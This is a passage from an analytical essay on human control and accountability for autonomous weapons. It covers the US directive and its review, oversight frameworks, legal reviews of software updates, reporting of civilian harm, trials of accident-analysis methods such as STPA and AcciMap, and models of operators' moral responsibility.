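| Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approve or refuse fielding | Test results, training and doctrine, legal review |
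| Deputy secretary of defense | Waive the senior review if the military need is urgent | The request for a waiver |
| Testers | Test hardware and software, and repeat tests after changes | Trials in realistic conditions |
| Commanders and operators | Decide how, when and where to use the weapon | Training, the weapon's display |

Under the American directive, a weapon's design must leave room for its commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved more broadly in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The directive is close to the Australian view but more precise about who makes the main decisions, because it names the officials.

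One exemption from the senior review covers systems that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks while operators supervise them. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. Exempt weapons must still meet the ordinary requirements for testing and training. There are good reasons for the exemption, since such weapons have been in service for decades and protect people who may otherwise be killed within seconds. But a weapon of this kind killed the crew of the Tornado, and the errors began with target criteria that senior officials might have questioned.

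Both approvals come before anyone uses the weapon in combat. They can keep a bad weapon out of service, but the approving officials won't learn from them if a weapon later begins to attack the wrong things. The officials depend on reports from the commands to find that out, or on a new review if a change to the weapon requires one.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the aim was to keep up with fast-changing technology. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the department would protect its own personnel and allies if the new rules sped up fielding, shortened testing or made it harder for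 commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

The senator's three concerns affect different parts of the control structure. Faster fielding gives the senior officials less time to decide. Shorter testing gives them less feedback to base the decision on, even if they keep their full authority to refuse a weapon. Yearly reviews could improve control by giving the people who write the rules a regular occasion to change them in response to incidents, but someone would still have to send them the incident reports.

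### Nine blocks for one weapon

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof objected to the habit of judging human control by looking at one operator and one weapon. She studied how armed forces spread control through the targeting process, by which they choose targets and the means to attack them. NATO's version has six phases:

1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff identify and study possible targets.
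3. They compare the weapons that could achieve the desired effect.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. The assigned units plan and carry out the mission.
6. Staff assess the result and whether another attack is necessary.

Trabucco's drone operator would appear only in the fifth phase, and so would a pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates that others have chosen.

Planning alone is not necessarily enough for control, because a planner, like the crew that launches a Harpy, cannot know who will be near the target hours later. The Dutch government took a "wider loop" view, in which commanders exercise meaningful human control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider this definition of control too permissive. They think attempts to find one formula for all weapons and uses tend to be either too permissive or too restrictive.

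Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum also thought that most definitions of control were too narrow and left out institutions. Their Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework has three layers. The technical layer is the weapon itself, the sociotechnical layer is the people who use it, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise those people. Each layer needs some form of control before, during and after the weapon is used, which gives nine blocks.

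They tested the framework by trying to fill the blocks with the control instruments that the Dutch armed forces already use.

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | UN or NATO mandate for the mission | Targeting process | Evaluation for parliament |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement, area of responsibility | Forward air controller | After-action report |
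| Technical | Setting that limits when a weapon may fire | Guidance, in some missiles | Damage assessment |

For conventional weapons, they could fill every block. When they considered an autonomous weapon instead, they found two gaps, both in the middle column. No independent institution oversees the weapon while it is deployed, and nobody in the sociotechnical layer controls the particular actions it takes to reach its goal.

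Weapons that aren't autonomous can also lack an independent overseer. In the Netherlands, the targeting process occupies that block, but the armed forces run it themselves. Soldiers who break the law may have to answer to a military court, but only afterwards. The same was true when a pilot dropped the bomb. Autonomy makes the gap more serious because there may be no pilot or air controller in the layer below to notice a mistake.

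The lack of control over particular actions follows almost directly from the definition of an autonomous weapon, so it isn't really a finding of the framework. Verdiesen and her colleagues acknowledge that most weapons are "fire-and-forget" and have no feedback loop after launch. Nobody can control a shell in flight either, but it lands within a minute or so where the gunner aimed it. A weapon that searches for nine hours can encounter many situations nobody considered at launch. How much this lack of control matters therefore depends on how long the weapon operates, how far it can travel and whether the crew can still call it off.

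Their exercise shows that the framework can organize the instruments of one well-run European force, but not that those instruments work. A block counts as filled if an instrument exists, even if the people responsible for it lack the information or authority to use it properly. An STPA of each block would also cover that information and authority.

Verdiesen and her colleagues leave the design of an overseer to later work. Such a body would need a duty to act, live or nearly live information, and some power over the weapon's use. It could hardly judge individual attacks, because even the crew may be too slow for that. But it could review a day's attacks together, notice that a weapon keeps selecting agricultural vehicles, and suspend that version of the software. Commanders would probably object to an outsider who could switch off a weapon during a battle. One compromise would be to let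 the overseer suspend attacks near civilians while leaving the weapon available against other targets, such as incoming missiles.

### Updates after approval

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. An approval applies to the weapon that the reviewers examined, which may differ from the one in use a year later. The article doesn't specify when a software update makes a weapon new enough to need another review.

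Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider the traditional review during acquisition too narrow for autonomous weapons. They want lawyers involved from the design stage, possibly earlier in state-funded research, and legal review to continue while the weapon is in use. Continued review would assign the duty missing in the case of the loitering munition, whose approval remained in force when the brigade moved from the desert to farmland.

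The American directive already does some of this. If a weapon's software changes, for example by learning from new data, testers have to check again that the weapon is safe and works as intended. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved. So on paper, the brigade's move to farmland could itself trigger a review.

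In practice, somebody would still have to tell the reviewers that the brigade had moved. The duty to review and the power to refuse both exist, but the feedback that should trigger them has to pass from the operational side of the department to the side that buys and approves weapons.

The word "substantially" also creates a difficulty when software changes gradually. Suppose a manufacturer sends a small software update every month for two years. A manager who compares each version with the previous one may never find a substantial difference, even if the twenty-fourth version has little in common with the one the officials approved. Each version therefore has to be compared with the approved one. It would also help if someone other than the manufacturer made the comparison, since a new review delays the manufacturer's product. A fixed expiry date for approvals would avoid the problem, though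 some of the resulting reviews would turn out to be unnecessary.

### When a weapon kills civilians

The people who wrote a weapon's rules can correct them only if they find out what went wrong. After each use of a weapon, Dutch units file a report that goes through the military police to the public prosecutor, who is outside the chain of command. This check is more independent than those in many other forces, but a prosecutor mainly looks for crimes. If a weapon has mistaken a tractor for a tank and everyone followed the rules, the prosecutor may correctly conclude that there is no case. The software's developers, the legal reviewers and the people who wrote the rules of engagement would still need to know about the mistake.

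Verdiesen and her colleagues found that the Dutch forces often use such reports to adjust their rules of engagement, since the military controls both. The government also evaluates each finished mission for parliament, and sometimes orders a second review five years later. But these findings often do not influence the mandate for the next mission, perhaps because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the evaluation is a national document.

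Evaluators would discover civilian harm in stage nine of Australia's system. They would probably start from the damage assessment and the weapon's own records. Those records contain the software's process model, so a weapon that mistook a tractor for an armoured vehicle will also have recorded destroying an armoured vehicle. Evaluators who rely on these records will count the mistake as a success. To find the mistake, they need a source independent of the weapon, such as a ground patrol, a hospital or the family of the farmer who was killed. In a remote area, nobody may be responsible for consulting such sources.

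Verdiesen and her colleagues describe three reasons why an investigation might fail to get an explanation. The designers may have built the weapon so that nobody can retrieve information about its decisions. Or the information may be available, but the operators lack the skill to interpret it (and perhaps the motivation, if they never expect to have to). Finally, the operators may be able to explain what happened, but no institution can make them do so. Better logging would solve only the first problem.

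Devitt and Copeland report a proposal in the Australian method for developers to keep records of an AI system's training, testing and assumptions. Investigators could "rewind" the decision process after a bad outcome, and government auditors could see the records, as could the public where appropriate. The proposal depends on somebody recognizing the outcome as bad. Devitt and Copeland observe that decisions may get no scrutiny if they seem to have gone well.

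A country that wanted to close this loop would have to send each credible report of civilian harm to several places, including the prosecutor and the weapon's reviewers. Their needs could conflict, because a crew will be more open about a software error if the prosecutor isn't reading the same statement. Witnesses in the Black Hawk case may have shaped their testimony for fear of prosecution. Civil aviation has long kept safety and criminal investigations separate for this reason. An armed force could do the same, provided that safety investigations were not used to keep evidence of crimes from the prosecutor.

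### Allies and suppliers

National rules bind one country's forces, but wars often involve several countries. After the Tornado accident, Britain knew what changes it wanted in Patriot but had no authority to make them. The senior American officials who approve a weapon have no control over an ally's aircraft codes, and the ally takes no part in their review.

Gallego raised several such problems. An announcement from the U.S. Senate (2026) lists some of his six questions, including how the updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the department had told allies about the weapons it was deploying. He also asked whether anyone had studied how an adversary might cause an incident to make the United States lose its bases or overflight rights. An STPA-Sec analysis would include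 such a provocation among its scenarios.

Host countries are in a particularly weak position. A government that allows a foreign base on its territory has a duty to protect the people living around it, but may not know which autonomous weapons are on the base, what they would attack, or who could switch them off. Its one powerful means of control, withdrawing permission for the base, is too drastic for adjusting a target list. An agreement between the two countries could add milder controls, such as excluding certain areas or requiring notice before a crew activates a weapon.

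A different problem arises when separate suppliers make parts of the same weapon. CSIS argues that the weapon is no longer only the drone that delivers the explosive, because software now combines sensor data, selects targets and determines when to strike. CSIS wants governments to define and regulate this software as a weapon system in its own right. Suppose one company sells an army targeting software and another sells it drones. Testers find that the drones reliably hit the coordinates they receive and that the software is accurate with the cameras in its trial, but nobody tests the software with the drones' cheaper cameras. Each product meets its specification, and the reviewers of each can reasonably treat the other as somebody else's responsibility.

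The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's working draft as of 18 December 2025, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target. Under this description, the software and the drones could count as one system even if the army bought them under separate contracts. The army would still have to appoint someone to review them together.

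Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* is more cautious than CSIS about rewriting the American rules. It favours tightening the existing definitions, since people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably and may overlook dangers as a result. The definitions matter to the control structure because they determine which review each weapon gets. A targeting program that counts only as an aid to a human decision may escape the senior review.

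### How high the structure should go

The Geneva talks could in principle add a level of control above governments. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces how UN special rapporteurs and civil society groups first raised concerns in public. Formal talks followed in Geneva, with further efforts in New York and in regional groups. SIPRI expected 2026 to be a turning point.

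According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states in 2025 whether, in some situations, people could exercise control more indirectly, before the weapon selects and attacks a target. Australia had raised this in 2019, and it was a central issue in the talks. If states accept such control without conditions, a government could claim to have met the requirement by pointing to its nine stages or its two approvals. If they reject it, much existing air defence would be in doubt.

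The November 2026 review conference postponed the matter by giving the experts another two years. For at least that long, the convention will contain no specific rules on autonomous weapons for an international body to enforce. Even a binding treaty would mainly assign duties to states. Nobody at the international level would have the feedback to tell whether states were complying without reports from them, or inspectors entitled to see how they approve and use weapons.

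Several governments have argued that no new level is necessary. Devitt and Copeland quote Australia's position that a specific ban is unnecessary "at this time" if states uphold their existing legal obligations. Russia took a similar position at the same session in 2019. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, it argued that existing law already limits such weapons and that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use them.

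These governments are right that the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever weapon a force uses, and a new treaty would not make such attacks more illegal. But all of the law's requirements can be in force while the controllers described above are still missing. A state may be legally bound not to attack civilians and still have no office that compares the current software with the approved version.

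The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in 2025 that analyses of control have to include democratic government. An analysis that stops at the ministry of defence takes as given the decisions to buy autonomous weapons and to fight with them, and covers only how to carry out those decisions safely. Rasmussen's hierarchy has a government at the top, but most analyses of weapons stop at a military headquarters or treat the government as a source of policy. An analyst following Suchman would ask what voters and their representatives can find out about these weapons, and what they can do if they object.

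A parliament can examine autonomous weapons without controlling government policy on them, as happened in Australia. In 2015 a Senate committee studied unmanned platforms and was "not convinced" that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons. It recommended that the government support international efforts to regulate them, but the recommendation was not binding. Eight years later, Australia told the UN General Assembly that the time was "not yet ripe" to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for one.

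The government was elected too, so its refusal was also a democratic decision, and the committee's defeat doesn't show that nobody was in control. A more useful test is whether the legislature gets enough information to disagree competently and has some means to act on it. The US Congress has given itself some of both. The Congressional Research Service notes that the defense secretary must notify the relevant committees of changes to directive 3000.09 and report to them periodically on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress can also refuse to pay for a weapon. An individual member has less power. Gallego could use his letter to ask the secretary for answers by 26 June, but he could not compel a reply.

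### Secrecy and public registers

Outsiders can read Australia's list of stages and the American directive, but they usually cannot see how either was applied to a particular weapon. They do not know which conditions the reviewers attached, whether a later update led to new tests, or whether a report of civilian deaths reached anyone who could change the software. Each of the four tests above therefore shows where a controller may be missing, but only people inside the force could confirm that one is.

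Some Dutch cities do much better with the algorithms they use on their own citizens. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied the public register of an unnamed city. It lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones, and labels each as high or low risk. One high-risk entry is Avola, a program that helps caseworkers determine who is eligible for welfare. The register shows which data and laws the program uses, what the caseworker decides, how to complain, and that the city has carried out impact assessments.

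De Troya and colleagues had eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices map the system around the program. An STPA based on their maps identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including that benefits could be wrongly denied, that the program's performance could deteriorate, and that people could be unable to contest a wrong decision. The study had only eight participants. Avola applies written rules, which makes it much easier to inspect than software that has learned to recognize tanks, so a register for weapons would probably reveal less.

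It would also have to leave out target criteria and test results, which an enemy could use to design disguises. But a defence ministry could publish much of the control structure without helping an enemy very much, including which office approves updates, how long an approval lasts, how many waivers it granted last year and who receives reports of civilian harm. Some of this information might still be sensitive in small forces, where the number of approvals could reveal a new programme.

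The Dutch experience also suggests who might read the secret part. Auditors in Rotterdam found it unclear whom their city's register was supposed to inform, and some researchers would rather direct such information to intermediaries who can use it. Municipal ombudsmen are a good example, because the city council appoints them and the city's staff must cooperate with their investigations. A parliamentary committee with security clearance, supported by engineers, could fill this role for weapons. Citizens would have to trust the committee on the details, but they could at least check in the public part whether anyone was responsible for reporting civilian deaths to the committee.

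De Troya and colleagues cite research that found registers also make organizations take stock of their own systems and look for risks. A ministry that had to name the office responsible for retesting updated weapons might discover that no office was responsible. The Dutch government already publishes evaluations of its military missions, including the rules of engagement and the number of times its forces used weapons. It could add how many of those uses involved autonomous weapons, and how many led to a change in the rules.

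## Trials of the methods

Researchers can test a method's reliability and validity to find out how much its results depend on the analyst. One analyst may find a real gap, such as nobody retesting a weapon's software, but a second analyst with the same documents might overlook it and report a different one. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when different people use it, or when one person uses it twice, and valid if that result is correct, as judged against some outside standard.

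### One accident, many analysts

In a thesis at the Australian National University, Branford wrote guidelines for AcciMap and had several participants apply them independently to the same accident. Each participant's results differed from those of the other participants and from those of AcciMap experts. Some of the differences did not matter, and a better procedure could have removed others. But some were significant and arguably unavoidable, because parts of the method depend on the analyst's judgement.

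*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four existing analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. The two STAMP analyses shared 65 percent of the causes they identified, and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38 percent. A conference version of the paper (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017) gave these figures as 61 and 31 percent. They may have changed because deciding whether two differently worded causes are the same takes judgment. Each figure also depends on a single pair of studies.

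The overlap between the two methods was only 8 percent. This figure cannot show which method was right, since each may have found real causes that the other missed, though Filho and colleagues treat it as a measure of validity. It suggests that an organization's choice of method could determine most of the causes it identifies. The conference paper also found that each study's recommendations reflected its analyst's focus and knowledge.

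The most detailed trial is *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023). Thirty safety practitioners and researchers in Australia learned AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, and practised on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. They then analysed a 2018 accident in Arizona in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian. Four weeks later they repeated the training and the analysis.

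The researchers treated each participant's first analysis as a prediction of the second. If a participant drew a link between two causes both times, they counted a hit (H). A link that appeared only the second time was a miss (M), one that appeared only the first time was a false alarm (F), and one that appeared neither time was a correct rejection (C). The hit rate is H / (H + M). An overall correlation uses all four counts:

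(H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

The measure equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the first analysis gives no information about the second. The researchers compared different people's analyses in the same way. The table gives means for the same analyst and medians for different analysts.

| Measure | Same analyst, four weeks apart | Different analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap: placing causes on levels (hit rate) | 0.76 | 0.57 |
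| AcciMap: linking causes (hit rate) | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| CAST: assigning causes to parts of the control structure (hit rate) | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| CAST: classifying the control failure (hit rate) | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| AcciMap: overall correlation | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| CAST: overall correlation | 0.47 | 0.49 |

None of the methods reached the hit rate of 0.8 that the researchers considered acceptable. AcciMap users were fairly consistent when they placed causes on levels. Their hit rate of 0.76 means that a typical participant put about 28 of the 37 causes on the same level both times. But only about a third of the links they drew the second time matched links they had drawn the first time. This is a serious weakness, because the links explain how a decision at one level led to an event at another. In an earlier healthcare trial, three teams using AcciMap drew 15, 31 and 21 links.

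Analysts agreed with each other significantly more when using CAST than when using AcciMap or AcciNet, but the tasks were not equally difficult. CAST users had to match 17 causes with control and feedback paths that the researchers had already drawn, while AcciMap users had to draw their own links among 37 causes. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if participants had built the control structure themselves.

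This limits what the trial can show about missing controllers, because analysts find or overlook many of them while building the control structure. In the munition example, an analyst has to think of including an approval board in the diagram before asking what information the board receives. The trial therefore tested whether people sort known causes consistently, but not whether they would notice the same missing controller.

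Most participants were also beginners in CAST, with only two reporting medium or high expertise. Each analysis lasted an hour, whereas real investigators have months and usually work in teams. A team might be more reliable than one person, but its report might also hide disagreement, since readers see only the version its members settled on.

The trials of validity had similar results. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021) compared participants' AcciMap, CAST and AcciNet analyses with an expert analysis and found the agreement unsatisfactory. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested STPA against two other risk prediction methods. One of these was the broken-links version of EAST, the kind of method that Salmon and colleagues applied to their imagined combat aircraft. STPA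 identified the most risks, but all three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them.

### Comparisons with standard practice

A method that gives different results when different people use it may still be better than the one an armed force uses now. Flight testers usually rely on test hazard analysis, in which they list the hazards of a planned test and the effects, probability and severity of each. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner assessed STPA as an alternative at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They applied it to a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320, driven by six electric propellers.

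The team analysed 33 control actions and identified 73 ways in which they could be unsafe. For example, the pilot might raise the flaps while flying too slowly, because the display did not mark the stall speed. In a traditional analysis, somebody might have dismissed this as a mistake the pilot would never make. STPA does not require estimating a probability, so the team had to consider when a pilot might make it.

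Building the control structure also corrected team members' mistaken beliefs about their own aircraft. They thought one component was a controller until the design engineers told them it was only a network switch. When they argued about whether a roll command moved the flaps, the engineer who had programmed the controller found that the command was in the code but disabled. An analysis that prompts people to check such beliefs can be valuable even if another team would have produced a different list of hazards.

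The main drawback was the time required. McCafferty and Bumgardner needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable with STPA, and the analysis itself took significantly longer than a traditional analysis would have. They concluded that STPA was likely to identify more risks. They based this judgement on experience, not on a count of the hazards each method found in the same aircraft.

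To keep the analysis focused, they also removed unsafe actions that required several things to go wrong at once. An air force that did the same might have excluded an accident like the Black Hawk shootdown.

In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016), a US Air Force major, compared the methods more directly. He applied STPA to one of the service's product tests, compared the results with those of its usual safety planning, and surveyed test professionals about the method's usefulness. He also added testing to Leveson's control structure as a stage between design and use, so that analysts could trace a hazard from testing into service. A survey like this can show whether testers would be willing to use STPA, but it is much weaker evidence about safety, because testers often cannot know which of a plan's warnings would have come true.

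The US Defense Department's standard risk matrix rates each risk by its probability and severity. Gregorian and Yoo (2021) argue in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* that its users overlook hazards they cannot quantify and often learn of them only after an accident. Gregorian and Yoo propose a matrix based on STPA that replaces probability with the effectiveness of the measures against each hazard. These measures are design changes, detection and response, and training and procedures.

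Gregorian and Yoo's matrix lets analysts rank STPA's findings, which would have helped a commander faced with the 130 mistakes the Black Hawk investigators identified. But the effectiveness of safeguards is a questionable substitute for probability. A very rare mistake that only training guards against could rank above a common one that a design change partly prevents. The ranking shows where protection is weak, which helps in deciding what to improve, but it will mislead a commander who reads it as a forecast of accidents. Gregorian and Yoo demonstrated the matrix on a future helicopter programme, so they had no accident record to check the rankings against.

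Leveson supervised both theses. People with no stake in STPA would be better placed to test whether it outperforms competing methods, though her supervision does not make the theses' findings wrong.

### Counting hazards and preventing accidents

Staff at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, came closer to an independent test. They tried STPA on control systems and found real flaws in the design, requirements and architecture that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. A design flaw is better evidence than a long list of hazards because other engineers can examine the design and confirm the flaw, although even a confirmed flaw might never have caused an accident.

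Most comparisons lack an independent standard. Hulme and colleagues measured validity against an expert's analysis, so the scoring treated any cause the expert had left out as an error, even if the participant who listed it was right. Vasiliadis and Dokas's simulated missions also had no independent standard.

Finding extra hazards can also add to a crew's work. The Dutch team could change little about its aircraft, so most of its remedies were procedures, including several separate checks of the brakes and flaps. Each was sensible by itself, but a weapon crew with forty additional checks may start to skip some, and the analysts cannot say which ones are safe to skip unless they know which hazards matter most.

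Serious accidents are too rare for their number to serve as an independent measure of whether a method works. Suppose an air-defence force can expect an average of three friendly-fire incidents per war, the number that involved Patriot in 2003. If the incidents are independent of one another, the force will have one or none in about one war out of five by chance alone. A force that adopted STPA and then had a single incident could not tell whether the method had helped.

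Kroll and colleagues criticize developers of artificial intelligence for adopting "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals," such as auditing and documenting models, without considering how these practices lead to safe outcomes. They recommend systems safety instead. But the same criticism could apply to STPA if an armed force completed the four steps and filed the tables without checking whether safety had improved.

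### Where the analyst stops

Analysts disagree partly because some trace an accident's causes further back than others. Those causes lead back through managers, ministries and elections, so every analyst needs a stopping rule, a reason for going no further. STAMP encourages analysts to look beyond the operator, but they still have to draw a boundary, and they cannot find a missing controller in a part of the organization they have not examined.

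Analysts could follow the rules of STPA correctly and still reach different findings, depending on where they draw the system's boundary. In the hypothetical case of the loitering munition that killed a farmer, analysts who consider only the crew and the munition will see that the crew left attacks switched on near a tractor, and will probably recommend better training. If they include the approval board, they can see that nobody had to review the approval when the brigade moved to farmland. If they include the whole ministry, they can also ask why reports of the brigade's movements never reached the board.

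A narrow boundary can also make an existing controller seem to be missing. If the analysts stop at the brigade and find nobody there who retests the software, they may report a gap even though a ministry laboratory retests it.

Kroll and colleagues write that systems safety includes as much of a system's development, operation and management as is necessary to assess how the system could lead to the defined losses. This principle is good but hard to apply at the start, because analysts learn which parts are necessary by doing the analysis. The Dutch flight testers set their boundary on more practical grounds. The design was fixed, earlier work had already covered component failures, and they had little time or money, so they concentrated on the control actions they could most influence. Partway through, they found they had not fully covered the dangers to ground staff, so they widened the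 analysis.

Their approach made sense for planning a flight test, but it would be riskier for judging whether people control a weapon, because the missing controller may belong to an office the analysts cannot influence. A squadron that analyses its own weapon will tend to find problems it can fix, and the ministry may then read the report as evidence that the only problems are in the squadron.

Analysts could reduce this risk by listing what they assume about everyone just outside the boundary. For the munition, they might list the assumption that the ministry reviews approvals when brigades move, then check it by calling the ministry.

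### A fair trial with a weapon

None of these trials used an autonomous weapon in service, and the closest case was the automated car. McCarthy's study of Patriot did concern a weapon in service, but one person working after the accident could not test whether other analysts would have found the same problems or whether anyone could have found them in advance.

A fairer trial could take place during a large military exercise with simulated warheads. Beforehand, the organizers would deliberately leave some duties unassigned, such as loading identification codes or retesting the software after an update, and keep a sealed list of which duties were assigned and which were not. Several teams would then spend the same number of hours examining the weapon and the organization around it, some using STPA and others the force's usual procedure. The organizers could count how many of the planted gaps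 each team found and how often it reported a gap that did not exist.

The teams would need to build their own control structures and choose their own boundaries. Some of the gaps should be in the ministry or at the manufacturer, where a team that looked only at the crew would miss them. The analysts should be experienced, and none should be an inventor of any of the methods or an inventor's student. At least two teams should use each method, to show how much the results depend on the team.

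Organizers can only plant gaps they have thought of, so they would also have to run the exercise, record near misses that nobody had planned, and check which teams had predicted them. To learn whether the recommendations work, the force could let some units adopt them before the next exercise and compare their near misses with those of the other units. Near misses are more frequent than accidents, though crews would have to be willing to report them.

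Such a trial would be expensive, and the force would probably keep the details secret because they would reveal the weapon's weaknesses. It could still publish how many gaps each method found and how many false alarms it produced. The manufacturer would have to stop updating the software during the trial so that all the teams analysed the same weapon.

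## What the models leave open about moral responsibility

Even if a trial showed that STPA could find every unassigned duty in an air-defence force, analysts could not use it to determine whether anyone deserved blame for those gaps. Leveson does not regard this as a defect, because she deliberately kept blame out of her method.

### Blame as the enemy of safety

Leveson writes that people investigate accidents either to assign blame or to understand what happened and prevent a recurrence. In *Engineering a Safer World* she treats blame as a legal or moral concept that has no place in engineering, and argues that looking for it hinders prevention.

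Investigators have no objective way to pick out the cause that deserves the blame. Lawyers and insurers know that an accident has many causes, but they name one "proximate" cause to settle who must pay, and the choice may depend partly on who can afford to. Studies also suggest that people high in an organization tend to blame the workers, while those lower down tend to blame the organization.

Blame may also make witnesses less open. A NASA reporting system for aviation incidents promised reporters immunity from punishment. Over nine years, breaches of the aviation regulations were by far the largest category of reported helicopter incidents. NASA concluded that this might reflect the reporters' wish for immunity more than the true frequency of violations. The promise may therefore have encouraged people to report, but it may also have distorted the figures.

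Blaming workers can leave a deadly practice in place for years. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, repeats an example from Leveson's book. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Managers blamed this on worker error. The government eventually outlawed coupling by hand.

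These are good reasons to keep blame out of a safety investigation, but they leave open whether anyone ever deserves it. McCarthy used Leveson's approach to study the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, and aimed at understanding decisions "rather than assigning blame." His findings about the crew and the commands above it can therefore show which moral questions remain after the analysis.

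### A share in the cause

A person can contribute to an accident without being at fault for it. According to *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, accidents arise from several factors that are each necessary but sufficient only together. The Tornado's crew contributed in this sense by following the published route to their airfield, since they might have survived on another route, but nobody would blame them for following it.

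Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much a person contributes when working with a machine. They discuss an earlier formula that gives a person's responsibility as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed for that person's action to make a difference. If a committee of three votes unanimously, each member scores 1/2, because one colleague would have to switch sides before that member's vote could decide the outcome. The Patriot crew would score 1, since they could have saved the Tornado just by holding fire. But anyone who could have narrowed the software's criteria for classifying an object as a missile would probably also score 1, so the formula does not divide responsibility between them.

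Douer and Meyer's own measure uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a system fires on half of the objects it meets, an observer who knows nothing else has one bit of uncertainty about each decision, as with a coin toss. Their formula compares this with the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows how the software labelled the object:

Human responsibility = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the decision to fire or not, Y is the software's label, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the decision, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty left after seeing the label. Suppose the software labels 50 of 100 objects hostile and the rest friendly. The table shows three possible crews, each of which fires on 50 of the 100.

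| Crew | Fires on "hostile" objects | Fires on "friendly" objects | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the label | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Follows the label nine times in ten | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0.47 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 |

An observer who sees the labels can predict everything the first crew does, so the crew adds nothing. For the second crew, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The third crew gets the highest possible score because the label has no influence on it, although its decisions are worthless. A skilled crew that got the same score by judging every object from its own evidence would deserve a very different assessment.

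Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simulated weapon in which one object in five is a target. The operator and the software detect different properties of each object and give mistakes the same weights. If the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 percent. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. If time is ignored, the share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have almost no influence on what happens.

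Their calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the software is and faces no time pressure. It also averages over many decisions, so it cannot give anyone's share of responsibility for a particular attack. A crew like the Patriot's, trained to trust the system and given little other information, would probably follow the label nearly every time and score close to zero.

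A crew that follows the software's label every time scores zero, even if it had a second source of information and was too lazy to look at it. So a low score, which seems to support excusing the crew, can itself result from neglecting a duty. The measure also does not divide the software's share among the people behind it, such as the developer who wrote the criteria and the battalion that left them unchanged.

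### Blame on the nearest operator

An operator with almost no influence can still get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organizations behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The risk is greatest when an operator has to approve more decisions than anyone could check. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza took an average of 20 seconds to approve each AI-generated target. If those reports are right, an identifiable person approved every attack but may have contributed very little to it. An inquiry that examined only the operators would leave out whoever decided how many targets one operator should approve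 in an hour.

Reason (1997), whose model of failed defences also features in the Sea King study, suggests why organizations keep responding to accidents by writing another procedure, or by blaming and retraining someone. These reactions may not prevent the next accident, but they relieve anxiety because people can be seen to do something.

Blame does not always fall on the person closest to the trigger. The British inquiry found no fault with the Patriot crew, and the only officer court-martialed after the Black Hawk shootdown was aboard the AWACS, not in the fighters that fired. Sometimes, though, the person closest to the trigger deserves blame. An operator who ignored a clear warning despite having plenty of time and a working abort switch is not a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little control over, just because others also made mistakes.

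### Reasons that excuse everyone

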